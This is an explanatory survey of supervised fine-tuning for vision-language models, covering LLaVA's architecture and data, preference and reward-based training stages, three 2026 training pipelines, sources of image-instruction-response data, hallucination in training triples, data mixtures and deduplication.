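# Supervised fine-tuning of vision-language models before preference optimisation

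## Where supervised fine-tuning sits in training a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can show it a chart and ask which year had the highest sales. Developers first pretrain the model's components on very large collections of text and images. They then assemble the components and train the model to reproduce given responses to requests about images, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and each training example consists of an image, an instruction and a response. Many developers then train the model further on judgements of which response is better or on rewards for correct answers.

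Those later stages start from the model that SFT produces. This model generates many of the responses used in later training, and a frozen copy commonly serves as a reference to limit how far that training moves the model. The quality of the SFT stage could therefore make later training easier or spoil it. Researchers still dispute whether a VLM needs SFT at all, and the experimental evidence is mixed.

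### The parts of a VLM and the path of one question

*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways of building a VLM into families. The most relevant design here joins a vision encoder to an existing language model, which often takes less compute than training text and vision encoders from scratch. It has three parts. The vision encoder turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The language model also works on vectors, one for each token of text, and predicts the next token. A connector, usually a small network, converts the encoder's vectors into ones the language model can take in.

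Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built an open VLM called LLaVA on this plan. One of their example photographs shows people packing luggage into a black car in an underground car park, and one of the questions about it is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" The encoder in LLaVA is CLIP, whose developers trained it on 400 million images and captions from the web so that an image and its own caption would receive similar vectors. CLIP produces a grid of vectors for the photograph, $Z_v$, each describing a patch of it. The connector multiplies them by a matrix $W$:

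$$H_v = W Z_v$$

The resulting vectors $H_v$ have the same dimension as the word vectors and act as visual tokens. The language model receives them in one sequence with the question's tokens. It then generates the answer one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and adding one to the answer, until it produces an end-of-response token.

The photograph reaches the language model only through those visual tokens. If a number plate is too small for the encoder to register, no later part can recover it, so developers work on resolution. Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues (2026) built *AMALIA-VL*, a model for European Portuguese that cuts a large image into up to 12 tiles and adds a small version of the whole picture for context. Connectors have changed less. The same team tried several designs and got the best results from a two-layer network, which is only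 slightly more elaborate than LLaVA's single matrix.

### Pretraining, alignment and SFT

The encoder and the language model are usually pretrained separately. The encoder learns from images and captions, and the language model learns by predicting the next token of ordinary text. By the time developers join them, the language model has often been trained further. LLaVA used Vicuna, which could already follow written instructions, and AMALIA-VL used a language model that had already been through preference training on text. Such a model can answer a request but cannot process images.

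The alignment stage gives the language model access to the image. Liu and colleagues took 595,000 images with captions and turned each into a request to describe the image briefly, with the caption as the answer. They froze the weights of the encoder and the language model and trained only $W$. This changes where the visual tokens land among the vectors that the language model already handles, but leaves the language model's own behaviour unchanged.

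SFT then uses image-instruction-response triples. The request might ask for a count, a long description or a step-by-step explanation, and the response shows what a good answer looks like. For an image and request $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in training. In the car-park example, the response begins by stating that the image features a black sport utility vehicle. At the word "black", the loss is high if the model gave that word a low probability after the image, the question and the words before it, and training shifts the weights to raise the probability. Only the tokens of the response count towards the loss. Each prediction also continues from the given response, whatever the model itself would have written up to that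 point.

Developers differ over which weights to update during SFT. Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and updated the connector and the language model on 158,000 triples, whose text GPT-4 had written from captions and object positions. Glória-Silva and colleagues updated all three parts. When the encoder is frozen, SFT can teach the language model to make better use of the visual tokens but cannot change how the encoder describes the image.

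The line between SFT and the stages before it has also blurred. In *LoopVL*, Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM with a language model of about one billion parameters and added a "mid-training" stage between alignment and SFT. This stage used 49 billion tokens of visual questions, documents, diagrams and mathematics, with instructions, and computed the loss only on the response tokens, which is the same mechanism as SFT. Comparing how much SFT two models received can therefore mislead unless the comparison also covers similar stages with other names.

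### Training on compared responses

SFT gives the model one response to imitate and no information about how much worse another would have been. Preference optimisation supplies that information through judgements of which response is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made into a three-step recipe for text models:

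1. People write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and SFT trains the language model on them.
2. People rank several of the model's responses to each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give a response a score.
3. The SFT model writes responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

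In the third step, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. The reward model is reliable only for responses like those in the comparisons it was trained on, so without the penalty, training can drift towards odd responses that score higher than they should.

In April 2023, LLaVA brought instruction-based SFT to images without any preference stage. Sun, Shen and colleagues added the other two steps that September in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023). They sampled responses from their own SFT model and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons that prioritised avoiding hallucinations (statements that the image does not support). They then trained a reward model and used it to train the VLM. They describe the result as the first large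 multimodal model trained with RLHF. It was the first with a openly published method, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), published the same month, OpenAI had finished training GPT-4V in 2022 by pretraining it on text and images and then applying RLHF.

RLHF is laborious because it needs a reward model and fresh responses throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs neither. It uses a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes against a reference model, normally the SFT model, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the most influence. In practice, DPO is much like SFT because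 both train on stored examples, but each DPO example also contains a response that the model learns to move away from.

### Training on checkable rewards

For some questions, no one needs to compare responses. If a geometry problem has the answer 42, a short program can check the model's final answer and give a reward of one if it is 42 and zero otherwise. Developers of VLMs often pair such checkable rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which studied mathematical reasoning in text models. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so the model grows more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest (*Reinforcement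 Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

If a model gives four answers to a question about a chart and only one is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are wrong, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them. PPO usually needs another network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score. GRPO saves that memory by using the group average instead.

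GRPO is often used with checkable rewards, so the two are easy to confuse. GRPO specifies how to use scores but not where they come from, and in *DeepSeekMath* itself they came from a learned reward model. DPO can likewise use preferences from different sources. The same project's analysis of training methods includes DPO on pairs sorted by whether the answer was correct. The source of the judgement therefore matters more than the name of the algorithm in determining which kind of evidence an experiment provides.

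A learned reward model can score any response, including a long description with no single right wording, but it makes mistakes that training can exploit. Sun and colleagues started their reward model from their SFT model and found that it sometimes missed hallucinations, which they traced to poor alignment of image and text in the SFT model. When the reward model is built this way, a defect from SFT affects later training through both the model being trained and the reward model. Scoring responses against a known answer avoids a reward model with inherited defects, but it requires questions that have a known answer. It also usually ignores everything before the final line, so a correct answer can follow a false account of the image. Because the two scoring methods differ in these ways, an experiment in which SFT helped or hurt accuracy on geometry problems is weak evidence about preference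 training on image descriptions, and vice versa.

Developers do not always keep to the division. Sun and colleagues combined their reward model with a penalty for wrong answers to questions with known answers. Some rewards that developers class as verifiable also depend on a learned judge. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for example, a language model checks whether answers in mathematics and science match the reference, while a fixed rule scores answers to multiple-choice questions about video.

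### Three pipelines from 2026

Developers no longer train most leading models with the three-step recipe. Lambert (2026) traces the change in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a lecture on text models. In 2024 developers added stages, including reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. In 2025 DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning central to training R1, with help from R1-Zero, an experimental model it had trained with GRPO and no SFT. By 2026 developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. Three VLMs from the second half of that period use SFT in very different ways within such plans.

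| | Nemotron 3.5 Super (October 2026) | LoopVL (September 2026) | AMALIA-VL (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model at the start | Pretrained on text only | Pretrained on 75 billion tokens of text | Already through SFT and DPO on text |
| Alignment | Warm-up of the connector | 0.33 billion tokens | 0.5 million items |
| Mid-training on images | None | 49 billion tokens | None |
| SFT | Two rounds, vision and language parts together | 16.81 billion tokens, encoder frozen | 4.7 million items, all parts |
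| After SFT | Checkable rewards and RLHF together, then specialists and a merger | GRPO on checkable answers, 0.006 billion tokens | DPO, 0.3 million items |

SFT has the widest role in Nemotron 3.5 Super. It is the first stage to use images in large quantities, alongside text for reasoning, chat, safety and software tool use, so it has to teach much of what other developers teach earlier. NVIDIA found it hard to teach vision and text together in a single round. It ran a large general round, then a small one with a different data mixture for abilities the first had not taught well enough.

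Reinforcement learning comes next, with a checker or a reward model scoring each response, depending on the task. After 120 steps, NVIDIA used the model as the starting point for separate specialists, including one for video and one for image tools such as cropping and zooming. It then combined the specialists into a final model through distillation. The final model writes a response, the relevant specialist computes a probability for each token, and training moves the final model's probabilities closer to the specialist's. NVIDIA froze the vision components while training the video specialist, so this training could change how the specialist reasoned from its visual tokens but could not improve the tokens themselves. Their quality depended on earlier stages, most of all SFT.

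LoopVL used about 2,800 times as many tokens for SFT as for reinforcement learning, or about 11,000 times as many if mid-training counts as SFT. These ratios exaggerate the difference in effort. The reinforcement learning figure appears to count tokens in the stored dataset, but GRPO also has the model write a group of responses to every prompt, and Qian and colleagues raised the limit for each response from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The ratio also isn't typical of the largest developers. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. A small part of LoopVL's SFT data, 0.26 billion tokens, came from a cold-start set, which contains examples that teach a way of reasoning in preparation for reinforcement learning.

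AMALIA-VL stays closest to the older order, in which DPO directly follows SFT. Glória-Silva and colleagues took the prompts for 100,000 of their preference examples from the SFT mixture, but had the fine-tuned model write new candidate responses. A stronger model made small edits to improve them, and a third model scored the 32 candidates for each prompt. Because the edits were small, the candidates stayed close to what the model in training was reasonably likely to write (close to on-policy). Another 100,000 examples came from the preference data of an existing VLM, InternVL3.5, and the rest dealt with safety.

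DPO raised AMALIA-VL's average over 18 Portuguese-language benchmarks from 54.5 to 55.1, so the model already had nearly all of its measured ability when SFT ended. Reading text in images improved most consistently, which Glória-Silva and colleagues attribute to better style and compliance with the required format. Scores for chart questions and captioning fell by about a point or less on most measures. These results come from one model and one round of DPO, so they are weak evidence of what preference training can do in general.

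## What an image-instruction-response example contains and how it is made

If a response in the SFT data mentions a dog that is not in the photograph, training still makes that response more likely, because the loss does not check the response against the image. The accuracy of an example therefore depends on its writer and on how much of the image the writer could see. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's triples without access to the images. Developers have since tried models that take images, people who describe photographs aloud, and text from published papers, and each source introduces its own errors.

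### A good triple and three faulty ones

The answer should depend on something in the image. The instruction should resemble something a user might ask, and the response should be true of the image and take the form the instruction calls for. The four triples below use LLaVA's photograph of people packing a sport utility vehicle (SUV) in a car park. The first comes from LLaVA's data, and the other three are made up to illustrate one fault each.

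| Instruction | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the vehicle parked? | The vehicle is parked in an underground parking area, likely in a public garage. | Good |
| Is it safe to pack luggage above the bottom of the rear window? | No, it can block the driver's view of the road behind. | Answerable without the image |
| What are the people doing? | They are packing luggage into an SUV while a dog waits beside them. | Invented detail |
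| Describe this photo in detail. | An underground car park. | Too terse for the request |

A user might well ask where the car is, and nobody could know that it was underground without looking at the image. The word "likely" also belongs in the response, because a photograph of a garage rarely shows whether it is public.

The advice about the rear window is true and useful, but it would be the same for any car, or with no picture at all. A model can learn to produce it without using the visual tokens, so the example doesn't improve the model's ability to interpret images. The dog is a different kind of error and is harder to catch because the rest of the sentence is correct, so a hurried checker would pass it.

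The response "An underground car park" is accurate but too short for an instruction that asks for detail. A model trained on many such pairs learns to answer requests for detail with only a few words. The same response would be good if the instruction were "Where is this? Answer in a few words."

### Testing whether the image is needed

Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, put a number on the first of these requirements. They ran a VLM over each training example twice, once normally and once with the visual tokens blanked out, and compared the loss on the response:

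$$S = L_{\text{blind}} - L_{\text{image}}$$

A high score means the image made the response much easier to predict, a score near zero means it made little difference, and a negative score means the model predicted the response better without it. Because both losses are averages over the response tokens, $e^S$ is a ratio of probabilities.

One of their examples asks for descriptions of image regions given by coordinates. It scores 3.47, which means the image made each response token about 32 times as likely, on a geometric average. Another asks, among other things, whether a cow's horn is large or small, and scores 0.21, a ratio of only 1.2. A third scores −1.21. Its answers say that an indoor scene is outdoors and that there is a "happy woman" on the left, though the picture contains no woman.

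In the cow example, a person would have to look at the horn to be sure of its size, but a language model can guess the expected answer from what it has read about cows. Training rewards a correct guess as much as an answer based on the image. Liu and colleagues found a similar case in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions on which they also trained LLaVA. One question is whether a rocking chair is made of wood or silk. The text-only GPT-4 chose wood, reasoning that rocking chairs are usually wooden, while LLaVA, which had the picture, chose silk.

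Such questions are common in tests as well as in training data. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that 2,190 of 4,751 benchmark questions (46%) were answered correctly by at least one of five models with the image removed. That figure overstates the problem, because some of the questions are multiple choice and any of the five models could have guessed correctly. Five independent random guessers would produce at least one correct answer to 76% of four-option questions. *CaptionQA* (2025) separates knowledge from luck better by having a text model answer each question ten times with the options reshuffled, then removing the question if the model does clearly better than chance.

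A test of whether a question requires the image can be too strict for selecting training data. *See2Think* (2026), a study of whether models reason with images, drops any question that a model can usually answer from a written description of the picture. Most of LLaVA's questions would probably fail that test, since GPT-4 answered them from written descriptions. They can still teach a VLM to interpret images, because the VLM gets the picture and has to find in it what GPT-4 read in the captions.

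An example can score highly and still be poor in other respects. For instance, few users will type four decimal coordinates and ask what is in the region they define, although a program that calls the model might.

### How Liu and colleagues made LLaVA's triples

Liu and colleagues started from COCO, a public collection of photographs with captions and labelled boxes around objects. They wanted a text-only model to write conversations about the photographs, so they turned each one into text.

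1. They wrote out the five captions of an image. For the car-park photograph, one is "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV."
2. They listed each object with four numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges of its box, as fractions of the image's width and height. The SUV is "car: [0.261, 0.101, 0.787, 0.626]".
3. They put this text into a prompt with a few examples that they had written by hand. These were the only human annotations they added.
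4. In the prompt for conversations, they told GPT-4 that it was a visual assistant looking at an image and asked it to write as if it could see. They allowed only questions with definite answers, including questions about things that are clearly absent.
5. They discarded the captions and boxes and paired GPT-4's text with the original photograph.

The examples made this way are of three types. Each of the 58,000 conversations contains several short questions about which objects are present, how many there are, and where they are. Each of the 23,000 detailed descriptions is a response to an instruction picked at random from a fixed list, such as "Portray the image with a rich, descriptive narrative". The 77,000 reasoning examples contain questions that go beyond the visible content. For the car-park photograph, GPT-4 asked what challenges the people face, and answered that they must fit several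 bags into one car without blocking the driver's view.

Liu and colleagues tested what each type contributes by training models on different subsets of the data. They asked each model 90 questions about 30 images and had GPT-4 score the answers relative to GPT-4's own.

| Training data | Overall score | Score on conversation questions |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT on these triples | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| Conversations only | 73.8 | 76.5 |
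| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| All three types | 85.1 | 83.1 |

Training on descriptions and reasoning questions improved even ordinary conversation, so the variety of the triples seems to matter as well as their number. The scores need some caution because GPT-4 assigned them and also wrote the training data and reference answers, each time from text alone. A model could score higher by writing like GPT-4. It could also repeat an error that GPT-4 tends to make without losing marks, since the judge could not check answers against the picture.

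Even the example that Liu and colleagues printed to explain the method contains errors. The object list for the car park includes a backpack at [0.755, 0.413, 0.846, 0.692] and a suitcase at [0.758, 0.413, 0.845, 0.69]. These boxes overlap by about 95%, so they are almost certainly one bag with two labels. GPT-4 could not check the photograph, so it repeated the annotation error and described two backpacks and two suitcases. It also misread the coordinates, placing one of the other parked cars behind the SUV and "slightly to the left", although the boxes of all three other cars lie at or beyond the SUV's right edge.

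Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, measured how common such errors are across the 158,000 examples, using an object detector and an image-text matching model to check each sentence of the responses. They estimated that 28.1% of sentences mention an object that is not in the image, 36.0% give a wrong relation between objects, and 33.7% give a wrong attribute, such as colour or size. The checking models make mistakes, so the true rates could be a good deal lower. Even if the true rate for objects were half the estimate, one sentence in seven would mention an object that isn't in the image, and SFT passes some of this tendency on to the model.

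### Giving the writer a better view

The obvious remedy is to use a writer that knows more about the image. *To See is to Believe* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4V, which takes images as input, to build the LVIS-Instruct4V dataset. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) relied on people. *OpenMedReason* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used medical papers, whose authors had already explained the figures. Researchers also still widely use an older method, converting question-answering datasets built for other purposes, because the answers already exist.

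| Who or what supplies the response | Scale | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model with captions and boxes (LLaVA) | 158,000 triples, about 80,000 images | Calls to a language model | Details that the captions and boxes do not settle |
| Existing question-answer sets | Often tens or hundreds of thousands of questions per set | Reformatting, plus model calls if reasoning is added | Terse answers in the house style of each set |
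| Model that sees the image (LVIS-Instruct4V) | 220,000 triples, 110,000 images | Calls to a stronger VLM | The stronger model's own misreadings |
| People who speak or correct (PixMo) | 712,000 described images and 162,000 checked answers | More than 21,000 hours of speech, plus the checking | Slips that the annotator misses, and traces of editing |
| Published text (OpenMedReason) | 196,000 examples, plus 250,000 converted ones | Several model calls per example, and most figures discarded | Questions whose wording gives away the answer |

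### Converting existing question-answer sets

Researchers built these datasets to score models automatically, which is easiest when answers are short and follow fixed conventions. Deitke and colleagues point out that answers in one document dataset must repeat the document's exact words, and answers in one chart dataset omit the commas from large numbers. A model that learns these habits scores well on the matching benchmark, but users find its answers irritating.

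To limit the damage, Deitke and colleagues put a tag such as "vqa2:" before each question from these sets. The model learned to give short answers when the tag was present and to write normally otherwise. Because the tag is part of the instruction, a response that would otherwise be too terse fits the request. Other developers get the same effect by adding a sentence that asks for a short answer.

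Deitke and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the converted sets alone. It averaged 72.5 on 11 benchmarks, not far below the 76.9 of the model trained on their full data. The gap was much larger when people compared the two models' responses to 500 questions. They preferred the model trained on converted sets in 8.4% of comparisons and the full-data model in 41.1%, and called the rest ties. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor measure of whether the responses in a set of triples have a form that users want.

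### Prompting a model that sees the image

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4V photographs and their bounding boxes from LVIS, which has the same images as COCO but finer object labels. GPT-4V wrote 110,000 conversations and 110,000 descriptions. For a photograph of a child at a table, LLaVA's data describes the child "eating from a plate of food". GPT-4V's version also mentions a wineglass to the child's left and a vase of flowers beyond it. Words for position, colour, count and material are more frequent across the whole dataset than in LLaVA's.

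They then took LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, and replaced its GPT-4 data with the new conversations, leaving the rest of its training unchanged. On a set of open-ended questions, with answers judged by GPT-4, the score rose from 63.4 to 70.4 with a language model of 7 billion parameters and from 70.7 to 76.7 with one of 13 billion. But on POPE, a hallucination test made up of questions about whether particular objects are in an image, the score fell from 85.9 to 84.0 with the smaller model and from 85.9 to 85.3 with the larger one.

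GPT-4V, which could see the images, wrote fuller responses, and the model trained on them scored better on open questions but was no better at rejecting objects that were not in the image. The new conversations were also fewer than the examples they replaced, and they had no separate set of reasoning questions. When Wang and colleagues trained on both datasets together, the POPE score returned to 86.0 at both model sizes. The drop may therefore have come from the mixture of examples rather than from GPT-4V misreading the images.

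A stronger VLM can also misread an image, and a model trained on its responses learns its mistakes along with its skills. Training on those responses also makes the developer depend on a company's model that others may be unable to inspect or use later, which Deitke and colleagues set out to avoid.

### Asking people to speak

People who type image descriptions tend to mention only a few obvious things, and they may paste in text from a commercial VLM. Deitke and colleagues instead asked annotators to describe each image aloud, at first for at least 60 seconds and later for at least 90. The annotators had seven questions to cover, such as what any text says and what is in the background. The recording served as proof that a person had done the work. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model edited the transcript into a caption.

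The captions average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO. The 1.3 million recordings, at a minute each, total more than 21,000 hours. Deitke and colleagues used the captions mainly for pretraining and included them again in SFT.

The question-answer data combined LLaVA's approach with a human check. An annotator chose an image and wrote a question about it. A captioning model trained on the spoken descriptions, together with text-recognition software, turned the image into text, and a language model answered from that text alone. The annotator, who could see the image, either accepted the answer or explained what was wrong and asked for another. This produced 162,000 question-answer pairs on 73,000 images, with questions like those users ask, such as "what kind of back brake is on this motorcycle?"

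The method itself can leave stray details in the responses. One example in the paper includes a question about what kind of doughnut a photograph shows. The response identifies cinnamon sugar, then adds that the topping isn't cheese, though nothing earlier in the example mentions cheese. An earlier draft probably made that mistake, and the correction was left in when the mistake was removed.

These question-answer pairs barely affected benchmark scores, which were 76.9 with them and 76.8 without. But when users compared the two models, the one trained without the pairs won only 40% of the time, leaving ties aside. The evidence for the spoken captions is weaker. When Deitke and colleagues had GPT-4o caption the same images, the resulting model averaged 77.5 on the benchmarks and won 55% of comparisons with the full model, again leaving ties aside. With only 500 questions, that is too close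 to an even split to show a real difference. These results support using human captions to avoid relying on commercial VLMs, with roughly equal quality, but they don't show that people describe images better.

Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same methods to video in the successor project, *Molmo2*. They collected spoken descriptions of 104,000 videos and had an earlier Molmo model add visual details from single frames, for an average of 924 words per video. Annotators also wrote 140,000 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answers using only captions from the team's own model, although it can process images. Human work on this scale is a small part of what some developers now train on. *Mage-VL* (2026), for example, describes a collection of about 54 million image-instruction samples.

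Writing examples from text alone works without a human check only when code draws the images. Deitke and colleagues had a language model write code that draws charts, tables and documents, and then had a language model write questions and answers from that code. The code determines everything in the image, so the model doesn't have to guess. This method produced 2.3 million question-answer pairs on 255,000 images, but it is limited to images that a program can draw.

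### Drawing reasoning from published papers

Some triples need a reasoning trace, the written steps before the final answer. A model can generate these easily, but Baghbanzadeh and colleagues argue that these traces reproduce one model's tendencies and assumptions, so they wanted traces tied to what medical researchers had written about their own images.

The dataset began as about 18 million figures and captions from biomedical publications. Checks for size, sharpness, borders and compression damage left about 30,000, and a language model then removed those with uninformative text, animal subjects or other problems. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote exam-style questions about the rest. It had to reject an item if the paper did not support the answer, if the question gave away the finding, or if someone could answer it without the image. The finished set has 196,000 examples, an average of more than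 six per surviving figure.

A medical VLM then drafted a trace from the image, the paper's text, the question and the correct answer. gpt-5-mini removed unsupported claims and rewrote the draft in a fixed order: the type of image and what it shows, the visible evidence, its clinical meaning, and the answer. A stronger model, gpt-5, discarded traces that still failed. The evidence comes from published papers, but models wrote every sentence already knowing the answer, so the traces justify that answer rather than record how anyone reached it.

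The dataset's total of about 450,000 includes some 250,000 examples without this grounding. They come from existing medical question-answer sets, with traces by gpt-5-mini.

An internist reviewed 100 random cases and found the answer correct and the reasoning faithful in all of them. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 still cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. The review also doesn't show that the image is needed, because the internist judged whether the evidence shown was enough to answer the question, and it can be enough even when the question's wording alone gives the answer away.

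Baghbanzadeh and colleagues tested for this by blanking out the images in their own benchmark, which they built in the same way. Their trained model's score fell from 78.5% to 58.9%. Every model they tried lost about a quarter of its score, and they take this as evidence that text alone is not enough. But even without the images, the trained model scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 (57.3%) and the model they had started from (47.1%) did with them. The trained model must have learned a good deal from the text of the questions, either medical knowledge or regularities in how gpt-5-mini writes right and wrong options.

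Baghbanzadeh and colleagues compared SFT on the converted sets alone with SFT on the full collection, for the same number of steps. Adding the examples from published papers raised accuracy on their own benchmark from 48.2% to 77.4%, but the average gain on six medical benchmarks built by other researchers was only about 1.5 points. This difference suggests that the regularities explain part of the gain on their own benchmark.

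## How much data to use, in what mixture, and how to filter it

In April 2023, MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, was fine-tuned on roughly 3,500 image descriptions. By 2025, the largest open fine-tuning datasets held more than 20 million examples.

| Collection | Year | Examples | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 2023 | About 3,500 | Detailed descriptions |
| LLaVA | 2023 | 158,000 | Conversations, descriptions, reasoning questions |
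| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | 665,000 | LLaVA's triples, converted question-answer sets, questions about image regions, text-only conversations |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-Instruct | 2025 | 22 million | Captions, charts, documents, code and mathematics, science, counting, general questions |
| FineVision | 2025 | 24.3 million | 185 subsets with similar coverage, plus computer-screen tasks and text-only data |

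Not all of these examples are triples. *OnceSelect* (2026), a study of data selection, found valid images in 624,610 of LLaVA-1.5's examples, which leaves about 40,000 without a valid image. The share without images is much larger in FineVision, which Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) made by converting more than 200 public datasets into one chat format. About 8.4 million of its examples contain only text, so it has closer to 16 million triples.

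Developers reuse these collections heavily. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) uses the 22-million set unchanged and adds video data. Qian and colleagues drew 77% of LoopVL's SFT tokens from the same set, 18% from a set on spatial questions and 3% from LLaVA-1.5's mixture.

### Whether more data helps

Wiedmann and colleagues trained a VLM with 460 million parameters on each of four open collections, for 20,000 steps each time, and averaged its scores over 11 benchmarks. They also measured how evenly each collection covers different kinds of image. A network turned every image into a vector, and they calculated the variance $\lambda_i$ of these vectors along each of their main directions:

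$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This "participation ratio" is 1 if the images differ in only one direction and $n$ if they differ equally in $n$ directions.

| Collection | Examples | Participation ratio | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 3.9 million | 87 | 35.9 |
| The Cauldron | 1.8 million | 129 | 38.9 |
| Cambrian-7M | 7.1 million | 153 | 44.6 |
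| FineVision | 24.3 million | 183 | 49.6 |

The largest of the four collections gave the best score, but the ranking by score follows image variety more closely than dataset size. LLaVA-OneVision has twice as many examples as The Cauldron but gave a score three points lower. Four collections are too few to separate the effect of variety from that of their other differences.

*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) compares its own 22 million examples with FineVision and with a merged set of 46 million that combines the two. Models trained on either set alone performed about equally, and the model trained on the merged set did best on nearly all 16 benchmarks. But the developers doubled the batch size for the merged set to keep the number of steps the same, so that model processed twice as many examples. Its advantage may come as much from the extra training as from the wider range of data.

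### How the mixture shapes the answers

Answer length varies greatly between datasets. Answers in FineVision's version of VQAv2, a widely used set of questions about photographs, average 2.5 tokens. LLaVA's original responses average 79, and the descriptions in one set written by GPT-4o average 638.

Suppose 70% of the examples that ask an ordinary question about a photograph have a one-word answer and the rest have a full sentence. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies. The model will then answer in one word about 70% of the time, and nearly always if it picks the most probable token at each step. Such a model can do well on multiple-choice tests and still be poor at conversation.

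The balance also depends on whether the developer counts question-answer turns or answer tokens. PlotQA, a set of questions about graphs, supplies 23% of FineVision's turns but only about 1% of its answer tokens. Two other subsets, one about documents and one about objects in photographs, supply more than half of the answer tokens. If a developer averages the loss over all response tokens in a batch, as Qian and colleagues did, long answers have far more weight than short ones. Averaging within each response first would give long and short answers equal weight.

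Dong and colleagues provide indirect evidence of the effect on conversation. They fine-tuned the same starting model on LLaVA-1.5's mixture and on Vision-Flan, a set of 186,000 examples covering 191 tasks. Vision-Flan's answers are short, averaging about 17 tokens in the filtered version that FineVision includes. The two models scored almost equally on POPE, a yes-or-no hallucination test, at 86.4 and 85.7. On open-ended questions, the model trained on LLaVA-1.5's mixture scored 67.9 and the one trained on Vision-Flan scored 35.7.

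The amount of data does not explain this gap. A model trained on a random 15% of LLaVA-1.5's mixture, about 98,000 examples, still scored 58.8 on the open-ended questions. The two collections differ in subject matter as well as answer length, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. It agrees with Deitke and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on converted question-answer sets fell much further in users' judgments than on benchmarks.

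### Stating the wanted format in the prompt

The usual remedy is to state the format in the instruction, much like the tags that Deitke and colleagues put before converted questions. Developers add a sentence such as "Answer with a single word or phrase" to the short-answer examples and leave it out of the conversational ones. The two kinds of example then no longer conflict, because SFT trains the probability of a response given the whole instruction.

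Sentences that state a task or format are common in LLaVA-1.5's mixture. In *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict instructions as well as responses, but left these sentences out because they depend little on the image. They identified them by looking for the most frequent sentences in the data.

The remedy works only if the model follows the format sentence, and a text-only study shows how it can fail to. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, always calling the moves up, down, left and right. When they asked for numbers instead, the models kept writing the old words. The models did about as well as before when the old words were counted as correct, so they could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the instruction. Giving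 the moves random names in each training example largely fixed this.

Some examples in a mixture include a sentence requesting a particular answer format, and others do not. If that sentence is always worded the same way, a model may fail to recognise the same request in a user's own words. Wiedmann and colleagues varied the wording of questions and the answer formats when they converted datasets, which should reduce that risk.

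### Removing duplicates and test images

Large collections draw on the same public sources, so they often contain the same image more than once. They can also contain images from the benchmarks that developers later use for testing, which inflates the scores. Wiedmann and colleagues looked for both problems in the same way:

1. A network trained to detect copies turns each image into a vector.
2. A program calculates the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
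3. It flags pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95.
4. For duplicates within the collection, people inspect the subsets involved and merge them where appropriate. For matches with any of 66 benchmarks, a developer can remove the training image.

The method can flag two charts drawn from one template even though their numbers differ, and it can miss two versions of a hand drawing that fall just below the threshold. Wiedmann and colleagues therefore left the flagged images in the released collection. FineVision has the lowest share of them, 1.02%, against 2.15% to 3.05% in the other three. Because FineVision is so large, that is still about 176,000 images, more than in any of the others.

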